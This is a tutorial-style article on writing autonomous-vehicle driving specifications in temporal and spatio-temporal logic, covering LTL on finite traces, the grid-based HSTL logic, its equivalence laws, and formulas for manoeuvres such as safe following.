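# Specifying autonomous-vehicle driving scenarios in spatio-temporal logic

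## What a driving specification states

A driving specification states what a vehicle must do on the road, precisely enough for a computer to decide whether a given drive complied. Engineers who build autonomous vehicles need such specifications because traffic rules and design requirements start out in ordinary language, which leaves open when a rule applies and what counts as breaking it. Spatio-temporal logic is one family of languages for writing these specifications. It combines temporal operators, such as "always" and "until", with spatial operators, such as "in the cell in front". The temporal part comes from Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 and which computer scientists use to state requirements on hardware and software. The spatial part is less settled, and the logics for driving differ mostly in how they represent the road.

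A driving specification might require a vehicle to "stay behind the cyclist at a safe distance until the opposing lane is clear, then pass." The ego vehicle is the one that must do this, and its controller is being specified or tested. The cyclist and any oncoming car count as other vehicles. "Behind", "at a safe distance" and "the opposing lane is clear" describe place, while "until" and "then" describe order in time. "Stay" and "pass" are commands to the controller. The requirement doesn't constrain the other vehicles, so the cyclist may stop without warning and the oncoming traffic may never clear.

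### Scenes, states and traces

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) uses the usual definition of a scene as a snapshot of the environment, including the scenery, everything that moves in it, and the relationships among them. A scenario is how the environment develops over a sequence of scenes. A scene contains far more than a formula needs. An atomic proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the opposing lane is clear", and a state in LTL is only the set of atomic propositions that are true at one moment. A trace is a sequence of states.

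Errors can enter between the scene and the state. *Ground truth* about a scene exists only in simulation. On a real road, as *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) points out, every scene is some observer's incomplete and uncertain view. A camera-based system may lack the position estimate needed to decide whether "near the obstacle" holds, a difficulty that motivates *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026). Because a formula is evaluated on the trace, the reliability of its verdict depends on the accuracy of the propositions in that trace.

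Four propositions are enough to describe overtaking the cyclist: *behind* (the ego vehicle is behind the cyclist in the same lane), *safe* (the gap between them, in any direction, is large enough), *clear* (the opposing lane is clear) and *ahead* (the ego vehicle is back in its lane in front of the cyclist). Here is a trace of five steps.

| Step | What happens | behind | safe | clear | ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
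| 0 | Ego vehicle follows; a car is oncoming | true | true | false | false |
| 1 | The same | true | true | false | false |
| 2 | The oncoming car has gone by | true | true | true | false |
| 3 | Ego vehicle is beside the cyclist | false | true | true | false |
| 4 | Ego vehicle is back in its lane; a new car is oncoming | false | true | false | true |

De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define when a formula is true at a position in a trace. An atomic proposition is true at position i if it belongs to the state at i. "Not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→) have their ordinary meanings. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

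### The temporal operators on a finite trace

The formula ○φ, read "next φ" (some authors write X for ○), is true at position i if there is a position i+1 and φ is true there. On the trace above, ○*clear* is false at step 0 and true at step 1. Step 4 has no next position, so ○φ is false there for every φ. For the same reason, "always next safe" fails at the last step of every finite trace, even if every step is safe. Writers therefore express rules about consecutive steps with a second version, weak next, which *LeanLTL* (2025) defines to be true at the end of a finite trace.

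Eventually (◇, or F) means that a formula is true at the current step or a later one. ◇*ahead* is true at step 0 because *ahead* is true at step 4. ◇*clear* is also true at step 0, but it is false at step 4 because the lane has filled again and there are no later steps.

The formula □*p* ("always *p*", also written G *p*) is true at a step if *p* is true at that step and at every later step in the trace. □*safe* is true at step 0, but □*behind* is false there because *behind* is false at step 3. Steps after the end of the trace don't count, so a driver who cuts in dangerously one step after the recording stops still satisfies □*safe*.

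Until (U) takes two formulas. φ U ψ is true at i if ψ is true at some position j, at or after i, and φ is true at every position from i up to but excluding j. For example, (*behind* ∧ *safe*) U *clear* is true at step 0 if the lane is clear at step 2 and both *behind* and *safe* are true at steps 0 and 1. ψ must be true at some point, a requirement that is easy to miss in the English word "until". The other two operators can be defined using U. ◇φ is "true U φ", and □φ is ¬◇¬φ.

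The whole requirement now fits in one line:

(*behind* ∧ *safe*) U (*clear* ∧ (*safe* U *ahead*))

At step 2 the lane is clear, and from there *safe* lasts until *ahead* becomes true at step 4, so the trace satisfies the formula. If the ego vehicle instead passes too closely, so that *safe* is false at step 3, the formula is false, as it should be, because the lane is clear only at steps 2 and 3, and a pass starting at either one includes the unsafe step. The formula does not require the lane to stay clear during the pass, and the English sentence does not say whether it must. To add that requirement, the inner part has to become (*safe* ∧ *clear*) U *ahead*, which the original trace also satisfies.

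Some LTL formulas mean something different on finite traces than on the infinite traces of programs that run forever. On an infinite trace, □◇*clear* means that the lane becomes clear again and again. De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that the lane is clear at the last position. The formula is therefore false in the table, even though the lane is clear at steps 2 and 3. The pattern □(ψ → ◇φ), which means "whenever ψ holds, φ holds at that moment or later", is still useful on finite traces.

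### What a spatial operator adds

These evaluations did not depend on what *behind* means, and the answers would have been the same if the columns had been named p, q, r and s. Nothing in LTL connects *behind* with *ahead*, so a trace on which both are true at every step is allowed. Users of the formulas have to exclude such traces by other means. *STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026), a system that builds driving tests from temporal formulas, runs a separate consistency check to remove cases where one vehicle is both ahead of and behind another. *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) lists the restriction to temporal aspects among the limitations of its traffic specifications.

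A proposition labelled "too close to the vehicle in front" may have no single truth value in a given scene, so someone must compute it for each possible future. In an example from *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026), the ego vehicle drives at 5 m/s towards a point where its lane leads into two others. The vehicle in the left lane is also travelling at 5 m/s, and the one in the right lane at 2 m/s. Which of them is "the vehicle in front" depends on the lane the ego vehicle enters one second later. The gap stays constant if it goes left, but if it goes right, a gap of 5.5 metres shrinks at 3 m/s and the vehicles touch after about 1.8 seconds, which breaks the rule that a collision must be more than two seconds away.

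A spatial operator brings part of that work inside the logic. It changes the place at which a formula is evaluated, just as ○ changes the moment, without moving any vehicles. A formula's truth then depends on a viewpoint as well as on a trace and a moment. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues, 2026) presents Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Safety (HSTL), which is designed mainly for highway driving and divides the road into a grid of cells. In HSTL, Front φ is true at a cell if there is a cell directly ahead and φ is true there. If POV names the cyclist's position, Front POV at the ego vehicle's cell means that the cyclist is in the cell directly ahead.

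The grid now defines "in front", so it is no longer an unexplained label. POV names exactly one cell at a time, so the cyclist cannot be both in the cell in front and in the cell behind, and no extra rule is needed to prevent this. The operator also combines with everything else in the language. Front □¬*hazard* means that the cell now ahead stays free of hazards for the rest of the trace, whereas plain LTL would need a separate proposition for each such combination. However, the grid is coarse. "A safe distance" becomes a number of cells, and specifying metres and seconds requires the timed operators of Signal Temporal Logic. Another approach keeps the logic temporal and defines the labels it uses in a separate spatial model. Saha and colleagues do this with a scene graph, a network of objects and their spatial relations. Their label *behind_bike* is true when the set of things ahead of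 the ego vehicle contains a bike.

### Describing a scenario and requiring a behaviour

So far the cyclist formula has mixed what happens on the road with what the controller ought to do. Some formulas contain only the former. Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, define a cut-in from the right as

φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ ◇¬φ₃))))

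Here φ₁ means that another vehicle travels nearby in the lane to the right, φ₂ that it has entered the ego vehicle's lane at the front side, and φ₃ that it is directly ahead within a set distance. The last part, ◇¬φ₃, marks the end of the episode. The formula is used to find cut-ins in recorded drives. If a drive does not satisfy it, the drive contains no cut-in, which does not imply that anyone drove incorrectly.

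Neurohr and colleagues call a formula in this role an abstract scenario, which, together with a model of how traffic can move, picks out a set of possible scenarios. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* holds that a scenario should contain no evaluation criteria. Labzhaniia and colleagues argue that even a large library of scenarios cannot cover every way traffic might develop, whereas a requirement such as a safety rule constrains behaviour in general.

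A formula's symbols do not show what the formula is for or who must make it true. For example, □*safe* is true whether the ego vehicle held back or the cyclist sped away. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous situations by adjusting vehicle paths until they fit a formula. Without further restrictions, satisfying the ego vehicle's safety clauses also changed the attacking vehicle's path, which removed the cut-in they wanted to test. They therefore label every clause with the agent whose motion it may change and the agents whose motion it may read.

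A simpler device, and a very common one, is an implication. The precondition gives the situation in which a rule applies, and the postcondition gives the behaviour that the rule then requires. For passing a bicycle, Saha and colleagues write, in the present notation:

(*behind* ∧ *safe* ∧ ◇*ahead*) → ○(*safe* U *ahead*)

If the ego vehicle starts behind the bicycle at a safe distance and at some point gets in front, then from the next step it must keep the safe distance until it is in front. The trace in the table satisfies this rule. If *safe* were false at step 3, the trace would violate the rule, because the precondition would still be true at step 0 but the postcondition would be false. Putting □ before the whole implication makes the rule apply at every step instead of only at the first. Even with □, *safe* need not be true at the moment *ahead* becomes true, so a car may pull in right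 in front of the cyclist's wheel without breaking the rule.

An implication is also true whenever its precondition is false, so a controller that never overtakes complies with every rule about overtaking. In the experiments of Saha and colleagues, no simulation met the precondition for overtaking another vehicle through the opposing lane, because both driving agents under test held back from overtaking. A record of no violations of such a rule means little without knowing how often the rule applied.

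Whether a specification holds can depend on events the controller can't influence. If the oncoming traffic never ends, the ego vehicle waits behind the cyclist at a safe distance for the whole trace, but (*behind* ∧ *safe*) U *clear* is still false because the lane never clears. *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2015) studies the automatic construction of controllers that must satisfy a specification however the propositions outside their influence change. No controller could meet this formula under that requirement, because *clear* is one of those propositions.

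Making ◇*clear* a precondition looks like the obvious repair, but it goes too far. On a road that never clears, the rule would then not apply, and the ego vehicle could tailgate the cyclist all day. A better choice is weak until, which drops the promise:

((*behind* ∧ *safe*) U *clear*) ∨ □(*behind* ∧ *safe*)

This keeps the ego vehicle in its place for as long as the lane is occupied. It also changes "then pass" from a command to a permission, and the specification's writer must decide whether that was intended. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) avoids the issue by excluding unrestricted "eventually" and "until" from its traffic rules. The rules' preconditions describe possible conflicts, such as those at intersections, and the rules then require the vehicle to stay within a limit it can maintain by controlling its speed and braking.

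### Uses of a formula

The same formula can be used in several ways, including to check a given trace and to find one that satisfies it. Checking is easier. Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are very hard in practice. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete when the trace's length is bounded.

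- Monitoring evaluates the formula on one recorded or running trace, as with the table above. The verdict concerns that drive and no other.
- Searching for traces starts from a formula and a model of the road, and produces traces on which the formula is true. The model checkers of Tulcan and colleagues do this up to a maximum length, and their output can serve as high-level motion plans.
- Proving compliance means showing that every behaviour a model allows satisfies the formula. Multi-Lane Spatial Logic, which Neurohr and colleagues date to 2011, had this purpose for highway traffic and deliberately left out vehicle dynamics.
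- Generating tests means constructing simulated situations that are meant to bring about the precondition, with the real controller at the wheel. Monitoring the resulting trace then shows whether the controller delivered the postcondition.
- Constraining a planner applies the formula before the vehicle moves, so that the planner rejects or avoids paths that would break it. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* translates its traffic rules into rules about the free space open to each vehicle, and these restrict the driving policy while the system runs.

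## Front, Back, Left and Right as operators on a grid

In the overtaking trace, each state was a set of true propositions. That is not enough for a logic with places, because "there is a hazard here" can be true in one part of a scene and false in another. HSTL, the highway logic of Tulcan and colleagues, therefore makes each state a map of the road and gives names to the vehicles on it. The H stands for "hybrid", which refers to these names. Logicians call a logic hybrid if it has terms that pick out single points, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hybrid Logic* traces to Arthur Prior's work in the 1960s. Control engineers use the same word for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. HSTL has no continuous motion, since its vehicles occupy whole cells at whole time steps.

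### States on a grid

The road is a grid G of m rows and n lanes. Rows run from 1 at the back to m at the front, and lanes from 1 on the left to n on the right. Cell (i, j) is in row i and lane j, so a vehicle driving forward might go from (2, 1) to (3, 1).

Each state consists of two maps. The map x takes an atomic proposition to the set of cells where it is true, which may be empty or cover the whole grid, so a hazard can spread over several cells. The map y takes a nominal, a name such as SV for the ego vehicle or POV for the other vehicle, to exactly one cell. On a grid of six cells, a proposition can be true on any of 64 sets of cells, while a nominal has only six possible positions, so programs that search through traces have far more possibilities to consider for each proposition than for each nominal.

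A trace t is a finite sequence of states (x₀, y₀), (x₁, y₁) and so on, all on the same grid. Here is one with three rows, two lanes and three steps, where h means "there is a hazard here":

| | Step 0, left | Step 0, right | Step 1, left | Step 1, right | Step 2, left | Step 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 (front) | | h | | h | SV, POV | h |
| Row 2 | | SV | SV | POV | | |
| Row 1 (back) | | POV | | | | |

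The ego vehicle (SV) starts behind a hazard, and the other vehicle (POV) starts behind the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle moves to the left lane, and the other vehicle moves up into the cell the ego vehicle just left. Then both head for the free cell beside the hazard and collide. The positions at step 0 are x₀(h) = {(3, 2)}, y₀(SV) = (2, 2) and y₀(POV) = (1, 2).

Because y gives every nominal a cell in every state, a vehicle can never leave the grid. No trace with more than m states can therefore satisfy a formula that requires a vehicle to advance one row at every step. The maps have no other constraints. Two vehicles may share a cell, which makes it possible for a formula to express a collision. A vehicle may also jump from one corner of the grid to another in a single step, unless a formula forbids it.

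### When a formula is true

The notation G, t, p ⊨ φ means that φ is true on grid G and trace t from viewpoint p. The table gives the whole language. In it, p is the cell (i, j), tᵏ is t without its first k states, and t[v ↦ p] is t with the name v placed at p in every state.

| Formula | Condition for its truth at p on t |
|---|---|
| ⊤ | none; ⊤ is true everywhere |
| a (an atomic proposition) | p belongs to x₀(a) |
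| v (a nominal) | p is the cell y₀(v) |
| ¬φ | φ is false at p on t |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ are both true at p on t |
| ○φ | t has a next state, and φ is true at p on t¹ |
| φ U ψ | for some state k of t, ψ is true at p on tᵏ, and φ is true at p on tˡ for every l below k |
| Front φ | (i+1, j) is on the grid, and φ is true there on t |
| Back φ | (i−1, j) is on the grid, and φ is true there on t |
| Right φ | (i, j+1) is on the grid, and φ is true there on t |
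| Left φ | (i, j−1) is on the grid, and φ is true there on t |
| @v φ | φ is true at the cell y₀(v) on t |
| ↓v φ | φ is true at p on t[v ↦ p] |

The remaining connectives, along with ◇ and □, follow from these in the usual way. Each temporal operator shortens the trace without moving the viewpoint, while each spatial operator moves the viewpoint by one cell without changing the trace.

At step 0, the ego vehicle is in cell (2, 2). Front h is true there because h is true at (3, 2), and Back POV is true because the other vehicle is at (1, 2). Left ⊤ is true because there is a lane to the left, and Right ⊤ is false because there is none to the right. Nested operators apply from the outside in, so Front Left h moves forward, then left, to (3, 1). The formula is false because there is no hazard in that cell.

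The viewpoint stays at the same cell when the vehicle moves. At step 0 and cell (2, 2), the formula ○Front h is true because the hazard is still at (3, 2) one step later, even though the ego vehicle has by then changed lanes and has a free cell ahead.

### The edge of the grid

At step 2 the ego vehicle is in the front row, at (3, 1). Front h and Front ¬h are both false there because the grid has no row 4. ¬Front h is true because Front h is false. Front ¬h and ¬Front h are both fair translations of "there is no hazard directly ahead", and they have the same truth value everywhere behind the front row. But Front ¬h requires a cell ahead with no hazard in it, while ¬Front h is also true if there is no cell ahead. In general, ¬Front φ is equivalent to ¬Front ⊤ ∨ Front ¬φ.

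The choice depends on what the edge represents. The left and right edges usually correspond to the sides of the road, so Left ⊤ is a sensible way to write "there is a lane to the left", and ¬Right ⊤ picks out the rightmost lane. The front edge is only where the model stops. The real road continues, and a vehicle in the front row satisfies ¬Front h even if there is a hazard beyond the edge.

*Exploring the bidimensional space* (Balbiani, Fernández-Duque and Lorini, 2017) avoids the problem by making the plane infinite. Its logic also has four one-cell moves, called up, down, left and right, and formulas for "agent i is here" that behave like nominals. Every move leads to exactly one cell, so, for example, "not (up φ)" and "up (not φ)" are equivalent at every cell. An infinite plane suits robots in open country better than cars on a road, where a controller must not plan to use a lane that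 doesn't exist.

Drivers often need to know about more than the adjacent cell. ⟨Front⟩φ is true if φ is true at some cell ahead in the same lane, however far. [Front]φ is true if φ is true at every cell ahead that exists. On a grid of m rows, ⟨Front⟩φ abbreviates

Front φ ∨ Front Front φ ∨ …

with m − 1 terms, and [Front]φ is ¬⟨Front⟩¬φ. Neither includes the current cell. From (1, 2) at step 0, Front h is false and ⟨Front⟩h is true, because the hazard is two rows ahead. From (2, 1), [Front]¬h is true. In the front row [Front]φ is true for every φ, even for a contradiction, and ⟨Front⟩φ is always false. A writer who wants a clear lane and also some lane to drive into needs both [Front]¬h and Front ⊤.

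On a fixed grid these operators are only shorthand, but on an unlimited plane they change the logic drastically. With Balbiani and colleagues' versions, which count the current cell as well, no program can list all the valid formulas (those true at every cell of every model). This holds even if the facts lie within a bounded region, as long as the region can be any size. Satisfiability in Compass Logic, an older two-dimensional logic by Venema, is also undecidable on the infinite grid, according to *A decidable weakening of Compass Logic based on cone-shaped cardinal directions* (2015). If a user of HSTL fixes the grid, the names and the maximum length of a trace, only finitely many traces remain, so a program can in principle try them all.

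### Nominals and the @ operator

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces nominals with an example about time. "It is raining" is true at many moments, but "it is five o'clock 15 November 2021" is true at exactly one, so it can name that moment. In HSTL the points are cells instead of moments, and the formula SV is true only at the ego vehicle's cell.

The operator @v moves the viewpoint from any cell on the grid to the cell named v. @SV Front h means a hazard is directly ahead of the ego vehicle, and @POV ⟨Front⟩SV means the ego vehicle is somewhere ahead of the other vehicle in the same lane. Both formulas are true at step 0. @SV POV means the two vehicles are in the same cell, which is how HSTL expresses a collision.

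Unlike Front, which can reach the edge of the grid, @ always has a cell to move to, because every nominal names one. @SV ¬φ and ¬@SV φ are therefore equivalent. The truth of @SV φ also doesn't depend on the cell where evaluation starts. At step 0, Front h is true at only one of the grid's six cells, so it makes little sense to ask whether the trace satisfies it, whereas @SV Front h is true from all six. A formula meant as a requirement on a whole drive should therefore have an @ in front of every part that depends on place.

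Inside □, the operator @SV refers to the ego vehicle's current cell at each step. □@SV Front ¬h, a plausible formula for "always keep a hazard-free cell ahead", is false from step 1. The ego vehicle meets the condition at step 1, where (3, 1) is free, but breaks it at step 2 because it has reached the front row and has no cell ahead. □@SV ¬Front h, which doesn't require a cell ahead, is true from step 1 onwards.

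In HSTL, a vehicle's name refers to different cells at different steps, whereas a name in ordinary hybrid logic always refers to the same point. Most of HSTL's surprising behavior comes from this difference.

### Naming a cell with ↓

To describe a movement, a formula has to compare a vehicle's old position with its new one, and by the time the vehicle has moved, SV no longer names the old one. The operator ↓v gives the current cell the name v, and that name stays put for the rest of the trace. The formula

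@SV ↓v ○@SV Right v

is true at step 0 of the trace. Its evaluation goes like this:

1. @SV moves the viewpoint to the ego vehicle's cell, (2, 2).
2. ↓v places the name v at (2, 2) in every state.
3. ○ advances to step 1, with the viewpoint still at (2, 2).
4. @SV moves the viewpoint to the ego vehicle's new cell, (2, 1).
5. Right moves it to (2, 2), where v is true.

So the formula means that the ego vehicle moves one lane to the *left*, because the old cell is to the right of the new one. In the same way, Back v in the last position describes a move forward. Anyone reading HSTL formulas has to make this reversal each time, and it is easy to get wrong.

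One can write a single move without ↓ or the reversal. @SV Left ○SV means that the cell now to the left of the ego vehicle will contain it at the next step. With several permitted moves, however, this style needs a separate clause for each, and every clause must repeat any further condition on the new cell. With ↓, the condition ¬POV appears only once, as in @SV ↓v ○@SV ((Right v ∨ Back v) ∧ ¬POV).

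Balbiani and colleagues instead add actions for motion. All agents act at once, and each steps up, down, left or right or stays in place. An agent is "here" after stepping up exactly if it was in the cell below before, which is the same reversal in another form. No action lets an agent make a longer jump. In HSTL, the trace only lists positions, so a formula such as the one above has to rule out jumps across the grid.

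HSTL doesn't separate names for vehicles from names for remembered cells, so a formula can use a vehicle's name after ↓. For example, ↓SV fixes the ego vehicle's name to the current cell for the rest of the trace, so SV no longer marks the vehicle's position. The formula ↓SV □SV is therefore true at every cell of every trace, no matter how the ego vehicle drives.

A rule about movement should normally apply at every step, including the last, so it needs weak next. If ●φ stands for "weak next φ", it abbreviates

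¬○⊤ ∨ ○φ

where ¬○⊤ is true only at the last step. *LeanLTL* gives the same equivalence for its weak next. The rule "at every step the ego vehicle moves one cell left or one cell forward" becomes

□@SV ↓v ●@SV (Right v ∨ Back v)

and it is true on the trace. The ego vehicle moves left after step 0 and forward after step 1, and at step 2 the rule requires nothing.

The edge of a grid is a boundary in space, just as the end of a trace is a boundary in time. The formula ●φ is equivalent to ¬○¬φ and is true at the end of a trace. Similarly, ¬Front ¬φ is the version of Front φ that is true where there is no cell ahead.

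### "Next" before or after the jump

Two formulas with the same symbols in a different order have quite different meanings for a driver:

- ○@SV POV advances one step and then finds the ego vehicle. It means that at the next step the two vehicles share a cell.
- @SV ○POV finds the ego vehicle now and then advances one step. It means that at the next step the other vehicle will be in the cell that the ego vehicle occupies now.

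At step 0 of the trace, ○@SV POV is false because at step 1 the ego vehicle is at (2, 1) and the other vehicle is beside it at (2, 2). @SV ○POV is true at step 0 because the ego vehicle is then at (2, 2), where the other vehicle will be at step 1. At step 1, ○@SV POV is true because the vehicles collide at (3, 1) at step 2, and @SV ○POV is false because no vehicle enters (2, 1).

Replacing ○ with □ turns this into a difference between a safety rule and something that isn't one.

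| Formula | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○@SV POV | false | true | false |
| @SV ○POV | true | false | false |
| □@SV ¬POV | false | false | false |
| @SV □¬POV | false | true | false |

□@SV ¬POV means that the vehicles never share a cell from now on. It is false throughout, as it should be on a trace that ends in a collision. @SV □¬POV means that the other vehicle never enters the cell where the ego vehicle is *now*. It is true at step 1, one step before the crash. It can also be false on a safe drive, since a vehicle following another along a lane enters cells that the one ahead has left.

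Even □@SV ¬POV does not rule out one kind of collision. If two vehicles face each other in adjacent cells of a lane and trade places in one step, they never share a cell, so the formula holds, though on a real road they would have driven through each other. The conjunction @SV ○POV ∧ @POV ○SV describes this exchange when the vehicles start in different cells, and a specification can forbid it with □¬(@SV ○POV ∧ @POV ○SV). The semantics allow the exchange even on a highway where all vehicles drive in the same direction, although it is less likely there than on a two-way road.

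### Laws that hold

Tulcan and colleagues prove a number of equivalences, which allow a writer or a program to rearrange a formula without changing its meaning.

Perpendicular moves commute. Front Right φ is equivalent to Right Front φ, and the same holds for the other three perpendicular pairs. Both orders end at the same cell, and on a rectangular grid the intermediate cells exist whenever the final one does. The equivalence can fail on other shapes. If a new lane opened on the right one row ahead, Front Right would lead into it, but Right Front would fail at the first move. A road with lanes that begin or end therefore has to be represented as a full rectangle, with a proposition marking the unusable cells.

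On Balbiani and colleagues' infinite plane, all moves commute, including left with right. In HSTL, opposite moves do not always commute. At a cell in the leftmost lane of a grid with at least two lanes, Right Left z is equivalent to z, but Left Right z is false because the first move leaves the grid. Tulcan and colleagues use □(Left Right z ↔ Right Left z) as a test formula on a 3-by-3 grid and describe it in a code comment as a spatial validity. The formula holds throughout the middle lane, but it fails at a cell in either outer lane if z is ever true there.

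A trip around a square returns the viewpoint to its starting point, so Front Right Back Left φ → φ is valid. The converse is not valid, because φ may be true in the front row or the rightmost lane, where the trip is impossible.

Spatial moves commute with the temporal operators. With D for any of the four directions:

- ○Dφ ↔ D○φ
- ◇Dφ ↔ D◇φ
- □Dφ ↔ D□φ
- D(φ U ψ) ↔ (Dφ) U (Dψ)

Front and ○ can be swapped because cells don't move. ○Front φ requires a next state and a cell ahead, with φ true at that cell in that state. Front ○φ requires the same things in the other order. Front □¬*hazard* is thus equivalent to □Front ¬*hazard*, because from a fixed viewpoint the cell ahead is the same whether one picks it once and watches it or picks it again at each step.

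Weak next (●) isn't on the list because swapping it with Front can change whether a formula is true. At step 2, the last step, in the front row, ●Front h is true because there is no next step, while Front ●h is false because there is no cell ahead. The two formulas differ only at the last step in a cell at the edge of the grid, but a program that rearranged formulas automatically would get that case wrong.

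The laws for names include those of identity. @a a is valid, and @a b implies @b a. If @a b and @a φ are true, then so is @b φ, a rule that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to Leibniz's law that equals have the same properties. In HSTL, two names may refer to the same cell only for a moment. If SV and POV share a cell, whatever is true at one is true at the other, including ○h, which concerns that cell's future. But ○@SV h and ○@POV h can differ, since the vehicles may have separated by then.

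The formula ↓v φ is equivalent to ↓v @v φ, because ↓v names the current cell v and @v then jumps to that same cell. The ↓ operator also commutes with next, eventually, always and until. For example, ↓v ○φ and ○↓v φ name the same cell, because ○ does not change the current cell.

### Laws that fail

The three-step trace contains a counterexample for each of the tempting laws below.

The formula **@v φ → ○@v φ** is not valid, because what is true at a vehicle now may be false at that vehicle one step later. For example, @SV Front h is true at step 0. At step 1 the ego vehicle (SV) is in the left lane with a free cell ahead, so ○@SV Front h is false at step 0.

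**@v ◇φ ↔ ◇@v φ** fails in both directions because the vehicles move. At step 1, ◇@SV POV is true because the vehicles meet at step 2, but @SV ◇POV is false because the other vehicle never enters (2, 1). If the recording stops after step 1, then at step 0 @SV ◇POV is true because the other vehicle moves into (2, 2), but ◇@SV POV is false because the vehicles have not yet met. The equivalence holds if v names a cell that ↓ has fixed, because such a name stays in the same place at every step.

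The equivalence @v Dφ ↔ D@v φ does not hold in general. At step 0, @SV Front h is true because evaluation jumps to the ego vehicle and then moves one cell forward, to the hazard. Front @SV h is false because evaluation first moves one cell forward from the current viewpoint and then jumps to the ego vehicle's own cell, where there is no hazard. The jump cancels the move, so Front only requires that the starting cell has a cell ahead of it.

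The equivalence ↓v Dφ ↔ D↓v φ fails when D is Front and φ is v. At step 0, the ego vehicle is in cell (2, 2). Evaluated there, ↓v Front v gives the name v to (2, 2) and is true only if the cell ahead, (3, 2), has that name. The formula is false at every cell, because no cell is ahead of itself. Front ↓v v moves to (3, 2) before assigning the name, so v is true there. This second formula is true at every cell outside the front row.

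## Five manoeuvres written as formulas

The simplest driving specification in HSTL is collision freedom, □@SV ¬POV, which requires the ego vehicle and the other vehicle to be in different cells at every step. This formula alone hardly constrains how the vehicles move. A parked ego vehicle satisfies it if the other vehicle stays away, and so do two vehicles that jump around the grid at random but are never in the same cell at the same time. Tulcan and colleagues therefore add formulas for where the vehicles start and how they may move in five driving tasks: following a vehicle, avoiding a hazard, crossing another vehicle's path, overtaking, and joining a platoon (a line of vehicles that drive together).

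### Idioms for positions and movement

Many of the formulas follow one of four patterns, which Tulcan and colleagues call modelling idioms:

- A global state formula has the form □α, where α concerns a single state and has to be true from every cell of the grid. Collision freedom has this form, since @SV makes the starting cell irrelevant.
- A static car never leaves its cell. For the other vehicle, one can write this as @POV □POV, which goes to the vehicle's current cell and requires the vehicle to be there at every step.
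- Relative motion keeps one car at the same distance and direction from another. □@POV Front SV, for instance, keeps the other vehicle directly behind the ego vehicle, so the ego vehicle's cell determines the other vehicle's.
- Fixed motion gives a car a list of permitted moves. □@POV ↓v ●@POV (v ∨ Back v) lets the other vehicle stay in its cell or move one cell forward at each step.

The Back v in this last formula describes a move *forward*, because v names the vehicle's old cell, which is directly behind the new one. The same reversal applies to every other move:

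| True at the new cell | Move |
|---|---|
| v | Stay in the same cell |
| Back v | One cell forward |
| Back Back v | Two cells forward |
| Left v | One lane to the right, in the same row |
| Right v | One lane to the left, in the same row |
| Back Right v | Diagonally forward and to the left |
| Back Left v | Diagonally forward and to the right |
| Front v | One row towards the back of the grid, like oncoming traffic |

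As before, ● is weak next, which requires nothing at the last step.

### Following a vehicle

The specification for safe following has three parts, joined by "and":

- @SV ¬Back ⊤
- □@POV ↓v ●@POV (v ∨ Back v)
- □@SV ↓v ●@SV ((¬POV ∧ Back v) ∨ (v ∧ Front POV))

The top line puts the ego vehicle in the back row at the start by requiring that there be no cell behind it. The fixed motion formula given earlier follows, and limits the other vehicle to staying put or moving one cell forward.

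The last line gives the ego vehicle's rule, which is to advance unless advancing would cause a collision. After each step, either the ego vehicle has moved one cell forward and the other vehicle is not in the new cell, or the ego vehicle has stayed where it was and the other vehicle is directly ahead.

Here is a trace of four steps in a single lane:

| Step | Ego vehicle | Other vehicle | What the ego vehicle must do next |
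|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Row 1 | Row 3 | Advance, because row 2 will be free |
| 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Wait, because the other vehicle will still be in row 3 |
| 2 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Advance, because the other vehicle will be in row 4 |
| 3 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Nothing, because the trace ends |

The trace satisfies all three parts. The ego vehicle starts in the back row, the other vehicle waits twice and then advances, and the ego vehicle makes the required move each time.

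Steps 1 and 2 are identical, with the ego vehicle in row 2 and the other vehicle in row 3, yet the rule requires the ego vehicle to wait after step 1 and to advance after step 2. The required action depends on what the other vehicle does next, because Front POV and ¬POV come after ● and so describe the next step. A controller that sees only the present scene can't comply with this rule. It would have to predict the other vehicle's move or learn of it by radio.

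Moving the test to the other side of ● gives a rule that needs only the present:

□@SV ↓v ((Front POV ∧ ●@SV v) ∨ (¬Front POV ∧ ●@SV Back v))

The ego vehicle now waits if the other vehicle is directly ahead at the current step and advances otherwise. In the example, it would still be in row 2 at step 3, one cell further back. This is safe because the other vehicle never reverses.

The two rules differ over whether a vehicle may enter a cell at the moment another vehicle leaves it. That question also comes up in multi-agent pathfinding, the planning of collision-free routes for several robots on a shared network. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) calls such an entry a following conflict and reports that most search-based planners allow it, while some other planners forbid it. In HSTL, the entry is written @POV ○SV, which is true at step 2 of the example. Whether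 it is dangerous depends on what happens within a step. If both cars move at the same speed throughout, the gap between them never shrinks, but if the car behind starts a little earlier, it hits the one ahead.

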